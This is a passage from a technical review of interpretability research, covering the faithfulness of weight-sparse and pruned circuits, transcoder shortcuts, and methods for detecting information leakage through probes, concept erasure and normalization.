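The rule limits how many weights are nonzero but not which ones, so their positions can also carry information. Suppose 1,000 of a matrix's 1,000,000 weights may be nonzero. Naming one position takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. Because the order of the positions doesn't matter, the whole pattern takes about 11,400 bits, or 11.4 per nonzero weight. Doubling the size of the matrix without allowing more nonzero weights adds about one bit for each of them. Gao and colleagues give the general amount as roughly L₀ · log N bits, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the number of all weights. They found that a larger model with the same L₀ had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Anyone can recover the positions by listing the nonzero weights, but counting those weights understates how much a network can store.

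The parts of a circuit are also used in other computations. The two neurons and two attention channels in the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 can matter on other text, and the team found that only some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning across all the pretraining data. Deleting these four components to remove string closing might therefore damage other abilities.

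The ratio is much worse in the bracket-counting model, where the explanation covers six channels with 283 edges and leaves out another 59 nodes with 1,217 edges. The team doubts that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. They say that in more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also do other things, though less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to a network at any level of sparsity.

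As with concept scores, an activation's size can carry information that its label leaves out. One dimension of the residual stream encodes nesting depth, activating more strongly for more deeply nested lists. When the team limited each node in a circuit to two values, the circuits still worked for some tasks but not others.

Redundancy is the clearest example of a network spreading its computation. Attention layers 2 and 3 both write the nesting depth to the same dimension. To simplify the explanation, the team deleted layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. They warn that merging nodes this way can hide superposition, because nodes that look identical may differ in ways that matter on other inputs.

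In the full model, setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the loss on the pretraining data by 0.004 nats, while replacing it with a multiple of layer 2's (plus a constant) raised the loss by only 0.0007. A copy of layer 2's signal therefore provides about four fifths of the benefit of layer 3's contribution, and the team considers the duplication harmless. The remaining fifth could come from other information that the merged explanation leaves out.

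### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained one dense and three weight-sparse two-layer models on simple English stories, then pruned them to find circuits for three tasks. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a name, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the two pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller.

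The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then compared them with the networks they came from.

He changed the "he or she" task into a nonsensical one, where the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, while the real task needed about 10 nodes. No ordinary story continues "when leo went to the woods," with "is", so the network can hardly have learned this rule in training. The rule must have come from the pruning, which probably joined nodes that distinguish male from female names to nodes that happen to make the two words more likely. It is somewhat reassuring that this circuit is larger, but an experimenter who saw only the 30-node circuit would have no sign that pruning had created the rule.

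In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word back to the name. The pruned circuit for "he or she" has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so averaging over all the words retrieves only the name. In this case the full network does perform a computation outside the circuit, which is to determine where the head attends. The task can be done without that step, so pruning removed it and the circuit doesn't show it.

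Drori gives three examples of nodes whose meaning differs between the pruned and full models. One node in a "him or her" circuit is negative on female names after pruning, but in the full model it is positive on male names. This is the mildest example, because the node seems to separate the same two groups in the same order in both models. In another circuit for that task, a node in the pruned model encodes the first name's gender at the end of the sentence and suppresses "him" when that name is female. In the full model, its value at that position doesn't depend on the first name. A third node identifies questions in the pruned model but not in the full one. The second and third nodes got their roles from the pruning, and whatever does these jobs in the full model must involve something else.

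A pruned circuit can fail on new sentences that the full model gets right. Drori pruned a model to find a circuit that chooses between "him" and "her", using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of the mixed-gender sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used only the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

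Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning data would rule out that mistake but wouldn't solve the general problem, because an experimenter can't include every kind of sentence on which two rules might differ. All 100 runs used the same network, so the differences between the resulting circuits came from the search.

To check directly for computation outside the circuits, Drori ablated each node of a full model in turn and listed those whose removal did the most damage, for example the top 20. Every circuit he examined was missing most of them. This could mean that the task's computation extends well beyond the circuit. He is unsure, because the missing nodes were often active on nearly every input and seemed to have no clear meaning. They may only keep later layers' inputs in their normal range, as a constant would.

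### How pruning can invent a circuit

A commenter on Drori's post reported similar problems in work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components, and attributed them to the many strong effects that cancel in large networks. Suppose one node adds 4 to the logit for "is" after a male name, and another subtracts 4. The two cancel in the full model, but if pruning deletes only the second, the first makes the pruned model predict "is" after every male name.

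Such accidents are easy to find because there are so many possible deletions. A model with 1,000 nodes has about 10⁵⁷ sets of 30, so choosing one can encode about 190 bits. Drori's sentences used ten names, and recording whether each is male or female takes only 10 bits. A suitable set could exist without gradient descent finding it, but on the nonsense task gradient descent did find one.

Drori also cites earlier work in which masking alone made networks with random weights perform well on image tasks. Another commenter thought this was no more surprising than finding a usable screw among enough random pieces of metal, and that such a find wouldn't show that a real screw tells us nothing about its purpose. This is a fair reply to the claim that circuits are never informative, but it doesn't help someone who has only the circuit determine whether the network uses it.

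Gao and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They chose mean ablation over patching between paired prompts because patching misses anything that is the same in both prompts. In their task on variable types, for example, both prompts use the same variable name, so patching would leave out the part of the circuit that copies the name. They acknowledged that mean ablation can push activations into unusual combinations, but argued that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches for the deletions that help performance.

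They also describe a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without harming the result. In early experiments, this standard was much harder for their circuits to meet than mean ablation. Some of the difficulty may come from random interference between nodes, and some from parts of the computation that the circuits lack.

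Normalization creates another shortcut for pruning. Drori found that deleting nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm enlarges what is left. Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each contribute 0.1 towards the right answer, and everything else in the stream has a length of 10 in other directions. Pruning keeps two of the 20 nodes and a tenth of everything else. If we simplify LayerNorm to division by the length of the whole vector, the normalized contribution towards the right answer is about 0.2 both before and after pruning.

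| | Full model | Pruned | Pruned, with the original divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution towards the right answer | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Divisor | 10.2 | 1.02 | 10.2 |
| Signal after normalization | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.020 |

After pruning, this rescaling can make two nodes appear sufficient, although the full network needed 20. The same rescaling helps a network partly recover from an ablation. When Drori kept the divisors at their original values during pruning, the circuits became much larger, which suggests that the computation was spread across more nodes than the small circuits included. Gao and colleagues' models use a variant of LayerNorm that also divides by the size of the vector, so the same rescaling could make their circuits appear too small.

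Keeping the original divisors did not reliably make circuits faithful. In one sparse model the new circuits did better on same-gender sentences, but in a smaller one they did worse. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, so one model may have had better settings by chance.

The main reason for caution about all these tests is that Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori switched to zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but he later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the "he or she" task took around 100 nodes. Another commenter, who had generally found that mean ablation gives smaller circuits, was surprised by the difference but considered the nodes with changed meanings a very clear demonstration. Nobody has reported running the same tests on the OpenAI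 models with mean ablation, so we don't know how many of those circuits would fail.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that his results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. The commenter who works on parameter decomposition proposes letting an adversary switch back on whichever discarded nodes raise the loss most. A circuit that works only because pruning removed a cancelling node would then fail. The adversary needs limits, such as having to make one choice for a whole batch of text, or it could also break faithful circuits by exploiting random noise.

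### The same shortcut in transcoders

Like pruning, a cross-layer transcoder can replace a network's computation with a simpler one. It learns to imitate the MLP layers of a trained model with a small number of active features, each of which can write to its own layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests such a transcoder on a tiny network whose workings are known exactly.

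The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Exactly one of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same goes for g and h with c and d. The second layer combines the comparisons:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

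The sum is 2 only if both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The computation takes two steps, and the answer cannot be computed without the first layer's results.

The transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but in one step. It learned a feature for each of the four input combinations that give a "yes", and those features wrote the final answer directly. Its second layer never became active. Someone reading the transcoder's circuit would conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the intermediate comparisons.

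The sparsity penalty favors having an early feature write the later result as well, instead of representing the second step separately. The penalty on an active feature depends on the length of all its outgoing weights, taken together as one vector. A feature that writes one unit to each of two layers therefore adds √2, or about 1.41, to the penalty per unit of activation, while two separate features that each write one unit would add 2.

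The researchers built this network by hand, so they know that it performs two steps and that the explanation wrongly merges them. For real language models, they have only indirect evidence. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while transcoders restricted to a single layer had about the same number in every layer. That fits a tendency to move computation into early features, but nobody knows the true circuits well enough to confirm it.

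Restricting each transcoder to one layer prevents this shortcut, since every layer's output has to match the original, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a network that computes absolute values, where even single-layer transcoders can work differently from the original network.

One commenter said faithfulness is really about whether an explanation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. Lange, who worked on the transcoder study, replied that two networks can multiply correctly on every input and still compute the answer differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The commenter didn't dispute defining faithfulness by how the answer is computed, but cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Which standard to use depends on the purpose.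 An engineer who wants to predict a model's mistakes can work with either account of multiplication, but one who plans to delete a step needs to know whether the network uses it.

### Fewer connections or fewer parts?

The sixteenfold reduction is in the number of edges, which sparsity lowers even when a computation involves just as many nodes. For example, a dense network has 100 edges between two groups of 10 nodes, while a network with only 1 in 100 weights nonzero has about 9 edges between two groups of 30.

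In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found something similar in vision transformers pruned after training. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, retrained the models to recover accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. These circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, than the dense model's circuits, which is roughly the reduction expected from removing weights throughout the model. But they contained slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuits averaged 15.0% of all nodes, and those of the four main sparse models averaged 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

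To address Drori's criticisms, Zhang required the circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and compared them only at equal levels of agreement with their models. Zhang also required each LayerNorm to divide by at least as much as it did in the full model, so that normalization would not amplify the surviving nodes. Removing that limit damaged the circuits of the dense and 70%-sparse models far more than those of the 90%-sparse models, which made the sparsest models' circuits look smaller than they were.

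Another experiment showed that these circuits reflect real structure in the dense model. Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights without retraining, then restored some of those in one class's circuit. Summed over all 100 classes, this undid 93% of the damage to predictions for the class whose circuit was used. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. For the American alligator, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after Zhang restored weights from its own circuit. The circuits came from the dense model before any weights were removed, so this test doesn't depend on how well a circuit works by itself.

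The node counts don't apply directly to language models trained to be sparse, because Zhang's models learned to compute with all their weights before losing most of them, whereas the OpenAI models learned to compute under a sparsity constraint. Drori's replication is more relevant because it measured circuits in nodes. His sparse models usually had smaller circuits even by that measure, although they were much wider than the dense model and so had more nodes available. This supports the claim that sparse training concentrates computation, but only to the extent that his zero ablation is reliable.

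Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, asked whether dense and sparse models use the same circuits. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, with 0% to 90% of the weights fixed at zero. When they compared groups of connections in a dense model and a 75%-sparse one, the circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The selected attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule broke the ties the same way in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply. Researchers who study sparse models to learn about ordinary ones therefore have reason to be cautious about claims that both use the same mechanism.

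Sheng and Fu also found a circuit that correctly predicted the effect of ablating some of its nodes. Some proofs combine two rules, such as proving "p and q" to prove "(p and q) or r". In a sparse model, they ablated the nodes that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for its separate rules. The model got worse at combined proofs but stayed largely accurate on proofs that used a single rule. Those nodes seem to do something specific to combining rules, even if another extraction method would have produced a different circuit.

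### Reading one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid the problems of pruning by studying individual weights instead of extracting a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when each weight matters across all the text a model normally handles. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules describing those places. For example, one weight in an OpenAI model matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

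They tested each rule f by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. If CE₀ is the loss of the intact model, ΔCE is the increase from removing the weight everywhere, and CE_f is the loss when the weight is present only where f holds, then

recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

A recovery of 1 means that all of the weight's useful effect occurs in the places the rule picks out. The inverse is the same quantity computed for all the other places, and it should be close to 0. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, its inverse was at most 0.25, and it applied to no more than half of all tokens. The "import" weight had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

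The strictest version of the test required a rule to work reliably on ten new samples of text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same work, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The last column is a better guide because many rules for dense models worked on one sample of text but failed on others. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the strict test.

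No one chose which other nodes to delete here, so the shortcuts that Drori found in pruning can't explain the result. Of his own two models, the sparse one had about six times the dense one's share of readable weights, even though pruning had given a misleading picture of how the sparse model's parts work together. Sparse training therefore seems to have made a real difference to the network, as he thought it might.

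The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Nearly all of them depend on the current token or its immediate neighbours, and none depends on longer context, such as whether the text is inside an open string. The string-closing circuit has to carry that information from one end of a string to the other, and rules about single weights can't express how it does so. Between 85 and 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed the strict test. Some may follow rules too complex for a short description, some may have effects too small to measure, and others may have a backup elsewhere in the network that hides their effect.

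## How can leakage be detected, and what can a clean result prove?

Cloud and colleagues included a test for leakage in their simplest gradient routing experiment. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. An encoder turned each image into a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilt the image from all 32. Gradient routing let reconstruction errors on the digits 0 to 4 reach the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and errors on 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16.

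The split was checked by training a new decoder, called a certificate, on each half of the code. Each certificate learns to rebuild all ten digits from the 16 numbers in its half, and its training doesn't affect the code. The bottom-half certificate had an average error of 0.08 per pixel on the digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on the digits 0 to 4, for which it produced nearly the same image every time. The top-half certificate gave the opposite result.

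### What a certificate can miss

Routing produced this split with the help of two penalties in the training loss. One was an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the code's absolute values, and the other penalized correlations between the two halves. The table gives the bottom-half certificate's average error over 20 runs in several versions of the experiment.

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
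|---|---|---|
| Routing, both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, separate decoders for the two groups | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties, trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No routing, L1 penalty, trained only on 5–9 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

An autoencoder without penalties gives usable codes even to digits it has never seen, so a low error in reconstructing the digits 0 to 4 from the bottom half of the code doesn't show that anything learned from those digits leaked into it. An experimenter needs to compare that error with the error from an autoencoder that never trained on those digits.

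The L1 penalty removes most of this surplus information. When the image is a 3, for example, routing keeps the reconstruction loss from affecting the bottom half, but the penalty still pushes those 16 numbers towards zero. When the image is a 7, the reconstruction loss counteracts the penalty.

With routing and no penalties, the certificate failed on every digit, so its errors on 0 to 4 alone would have looked like a perfect split. The shared decoder may have learned to rebuild all the digits from the top half, in which case the bottom half would not need to encode anything, or the certificate may have trained badly. Its failure on 0 to 4 is evidence of a split only if it succeeds on 5 to 9.

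The penalty may also hide some leakage. It makes the bottom half's numbers small for the digits 0 to 4 but not necessarily identical, so a decoder with large enough weights might still tell a 2 from a 3. An experimenter could check for this by training another certificate on the digits 0 to 4 alone, after rescaling each of the 16 numbers to a standard deviation of one.

Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say it takes heavy regularization. They also split the last layer of channels in an image classifier between two groups of 50 classes. The certificates again showed a strong split, but the classifier became much less accurate. The L1 penalty seemed to strengthen the classifier's split without being its main cause. The classifier's certificates rule out less when they fail, because they had only a pooling step and a linear layer, whereas the digit certificates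 had three layers.

### When a probe learns the task by itself

A certificate is a kind of probe, which is a small model trained to read specific information from a network's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

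| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe predicted random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Raw accuracy can also rank two parts of a network in the wrong order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A leakage test that compares a designated component with the rest of the network could misrank them in the same way.

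A high score on the control task doesn't always mean the probe is too powerful. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a different kind of probe reached 74.5% on random tags, even though other experiments had suggested it was the most selective of those compared. The paper questions the assumption that a representation contains nothing useful for the control task. For instance, a representation that makes each word easy to identify makes random tags easier to learn.

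More recent studies include controls for specific suspected shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Average AUC was higher for the real probes than for this control, by 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

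*Excess Separability* (2026) adds another control for studies that compare two sets of texts: the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets. After a routed region has been deleted, a probe could still tell biology articles from other articles by detecting words like "enzyme", so its success doesn't show that the model retains any knowledge of biology. A better baseline would be the same probe applied to a model never trained on biology.

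### Codes that a linear probe cannot read

Linear probes have less capacity to memorize, but they can miss information that the network could easily use. Suppose a hidden bit sets k to 1 or 7, and four activations enter a LayerNorm as (1, −1, k, −k) or (1, −1, −k, k), equally often. Later layers read only the first entry.

| Hidden bit | Average before LayerNorm | First entry before | First entry after |
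|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| k = 7 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |

The averages are the same because the third and fourth entries change sign. A linear probe trained on the activations before the LayerNorm, with the usual cross-entropy loss, does no better than one that ignores them. After the LayerNorm, a linear probe can read the bit with a single weight on the first entry, because a larger k increases the number that the LayerNorm divides by.

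*LEACE* (2023) proves that, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, no linear probe can beat the best constant prediction if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. Equal averages are enough because replacing a probe's outputs for a class with their average can't raise a convex loss, and for a linear probe that average is also its output for the class's average vector. If all the classes share one average vector, giving every input the same answer therefore does at least as well as the probe.

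The method introduced in the paper, also called LEACE, makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions that vary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example above, the averages are already equal before the LayerNorm, so LEACE would change nothing if applied there, and the hidden bit would get through. The paper's experiments on language models applied LEACE just after normalization. In the example, applying it at that point would make the first two entries the same for both values of the bit, but the third entry would still have a size of 1 or 1.4, which a nonlinear decoder could read.

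The guarantee covers only linear decoders. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete removal. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear decoder without damaging the data requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose, and in the worst case the information could be encrypted.

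Information can also be absent overall but present within a class. In a test on short biographies, LEACE removed gender from the embeddings of the language model BERT, and linear classifiers could then predict it no better than chance. The gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their true professions also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the experimenters retrained this classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. This could happen if gender could still be predicted within a profession, such as among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes protection across the whole dataset from protection within each class of the task.

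*LEACE* left open whether gradient descent would learn to get around such erasure if it were part of training. According to *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), the network can get around a fixed eraser without a nonlinear code. As the encoder continues to train, it can move private information into directions that the eraser doesn't delete, so the information gets through even though the eraser still works as built. To prevent this, the paper refits a separate eraser for each class every five epochs.

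A probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Erasing the information and measuring the damage is a better test, provided there is a control for the damage that any erasure would cause. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia 6.9B, however, erasing part-of-speech information raised the loss to 3.57. A model using word frequencies alone would get 2.66, so at least in Pythia, the erasure must have damaged more than grammar.

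### Information relative to a decoder

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that makes the choice of probe explicit. Let V be a class of decoders, such as all linear ones. The usable information that X contains about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. Their illustration is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but almost no usable information for anyone who can't decrypt it.

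In the LayerNorm example, the activations always have one bit of mutual information with the hidden bit, but how much of that information is usable depends on the decoder and where it reads.

| Decoder | Before LayerNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One hidden layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Computation can increase usable information, as the LayerNorm does here, even though it can never increase mutual information. A clean result at one layer therefore doesn't show that later layers are clean.

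A clean result means only that no decoder in the chosen class could find the information. If the aim is to show that a network can't use some information, the class should include whatever the rest of the network can compute. The MNIST certificates roughly meet this standard because they have the same design as the autoencoder's own decoder. Ruling out extraction by an outsider requires a class with much stronger decoders.

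The amount of test data matters too. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an estimate of usable information can be from the truth. One part of it depends on the complexity of the decoder class, and the other is

2B · √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

where N is the number of examples, the log-probabilities lie between −B and B, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With B = 5, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, this part alone is 0.24 nats. An estimate of zero would then leave room for a leak of 0.24 nats, and ruling out one a tenth as large would take 100 times as many examples. The real error is probably smaller, since the limit has to cover the worst case. But richer decoder classes also increase the other part, so a stronger probe needs more data before its failure means much.

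### Planting leaks on purpose

To find out how often a test misses a leak, researchers can apply it where they already know the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* does this for concept scores. Its test estimates how much the scores ĉ reveal about the answer y beyond what the true concepts c reveal:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage can be estimated by comparing two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, the other also gets the scores, and the difference between their losses is the estimate. This is a form of usable information, because the result depends on the type of classifier. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general version, which measures how much usable information one variable adds for a given class of decoders that already has another variable.

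To plant the leaks, the researchers generated random inputs with 500 or 2,500 features, some of which determined the true concepts. They added a mixture of other features to the concept scores and made the answer depend on both the true concepts and this mixture. Changing the number of features in the mixture gave 30 levels of leakage for each configuration. The researchers compared three types of classifier and averaged each estimate over five runs.

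The estimates fell as the planted leak shrank in nearly every configuration. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the steadiest results, while a small neural network became less reliable with noisy data. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for real information. This can happen when the classifier with more inputs overfits and predicts worse than the other. The study doesn't report how often the measure would miss a leak of a given size. The researchers also constructed the leaky scores by formula, and scores learned by gradient descent might be harder to decode.

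*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduces scores for task leakage and inter-concept leakage and tests them on trained models. One of its synthetic tasks shows why leakage must be measured against the true concepts. The answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the true label of one concept already contains 0.31 bits of information about the answer, so a concept score that also contains 0.31 bits has no task leakage.

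They report that their measures predict how models respond to corrected concepts better than earlier measures do. They use independently trained models with yes/no concepts as a reference without leakage, and say these models can't leak by definition. That claim is a little too strong, because experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues showed that many meaningless yes/no values can together predict an answer. The pattern of a concept predictor's mistakes can also reveal something about the input.

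*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a similar comparison but starts with the concepts least correlated with the answer, where successful prediction is most suspicious. It trains linear classifiers to predict the answer from the predicted concepts and from the true ones, then measures how much better the predicted concepts do. This test could miss leakage that is encoded nonlinearly.

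*Measuring What Matters* (2026), which builds synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, contains a clear false negative. It applied Parisini and colleagues' two leakage measures to four kinds of model, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage. Another model, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Testing for leakage in concept scores therefore also requires changing those concept scores to see whether the answer changes.

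There doesn't seem to be a published benchmark of this kind for leaks through normalization, but the four-number LayerNorm example suggests how to build one. Researchers could train small networks on a task that requires a hidden bit, with the connections arranged so that the bit can reach the output only by changing a LayerNorm's divisor. They could vary the strength of the leak by changing the gap between the two values of k. With values of 1 and 7, the first entry after normalization is 1 or 0.2. With values of 1 and 1.1, it is 1 or 0.95, a difference that noise could easily hide.

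The benchmark would also need two kinds of comparison network. In one, k would vary at random, so a test that reported a leak would be wrong. In the other, the divisor would reveal the bit, but the task wouldn't require the bit. A probe after the LayerNorm should find the bit in this second network, but replacing the divisor with its average should not affect the network's answers. In a network that relies on the leak, the same replacement should reduce accuracy to chance. Tools that treat the divisor as fixed should miss the leak.

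The people running the tests shouldn't know which networks contain leaks. They would also need many networks, because even if a test caught all 20 planted leaks, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The result would apply only to leaks like the planted ones, and training by gradient descent may produce a channel that nobody thought to plant.

### Choosing a test

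Only an argument about how a network is built can rule out every decoder. For example, no decoder can extract more than one bit from a yes/no value. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes a method that maps two groups onto exactly the same values, so no decoder can tell them apart afterwards. Experiments support narrower conclusions, for example that a given class of decoders, with a given amount of data, found less than a certain amount of information.

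The table shows which tests apply to the leaks described so far. Here a false positive is a reported leak that doesn't exist, and a false negative is a real leak that the test misses.

| Kind of leak | Test | Baseline needed | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information in concept scores | Predict the answer from the scores and the true concepts together | The same decoder with the true concepts only | Wrong concept labels make accurate scores look leaky | The model bypasses its concepts |
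| Information in the wrong part of a code | Train a new decoder on that part | A code that never trained on the examples in question | General features are enough to rebuild unfamiliar inputs | The decoder trains badly or can't read faint values |
| A concept that survives erasure | Nonlinear probes at several layers and within each class | Random labels and a classifier based on surface features | The probe learns the task by itself | The code is too complex for the probe |
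| Faint features amplified by normalization | Zero the faint activations before normalization and measure the loss | Random changes of the same size | Any disturbance at that point harms the network | The experimenter looks only at the top examples |
| Information carried by a normalization divisor | Replace the divisor with its average | The same change in a network without the leak | The network needs the divisor for stability | Fine-tuning afterwards lets the weights take over |
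| Forget data learned outside a routed region | Convert the loss after deletion into equivalent forget tokens, as Shilov and colleagues do | Ordinary models trained on known amounts of forget data | Shared embeddings learn from labelled forget data | Damage from the deletion raises the loss |
| Knowledge hidden after deletion | Calibrate the logits, then run a relearning test | A model trained on filtered data, retrained in the same way | Retraining teaches the tested facts afresh | Retraining is too short or badly tuned |
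| Computation outside a circuit | Ablate nodes outside the circuit and test new kinds of input | Random nodes with similar activity | Ablation pushes later layers outside their normal range | A backup does the same work |
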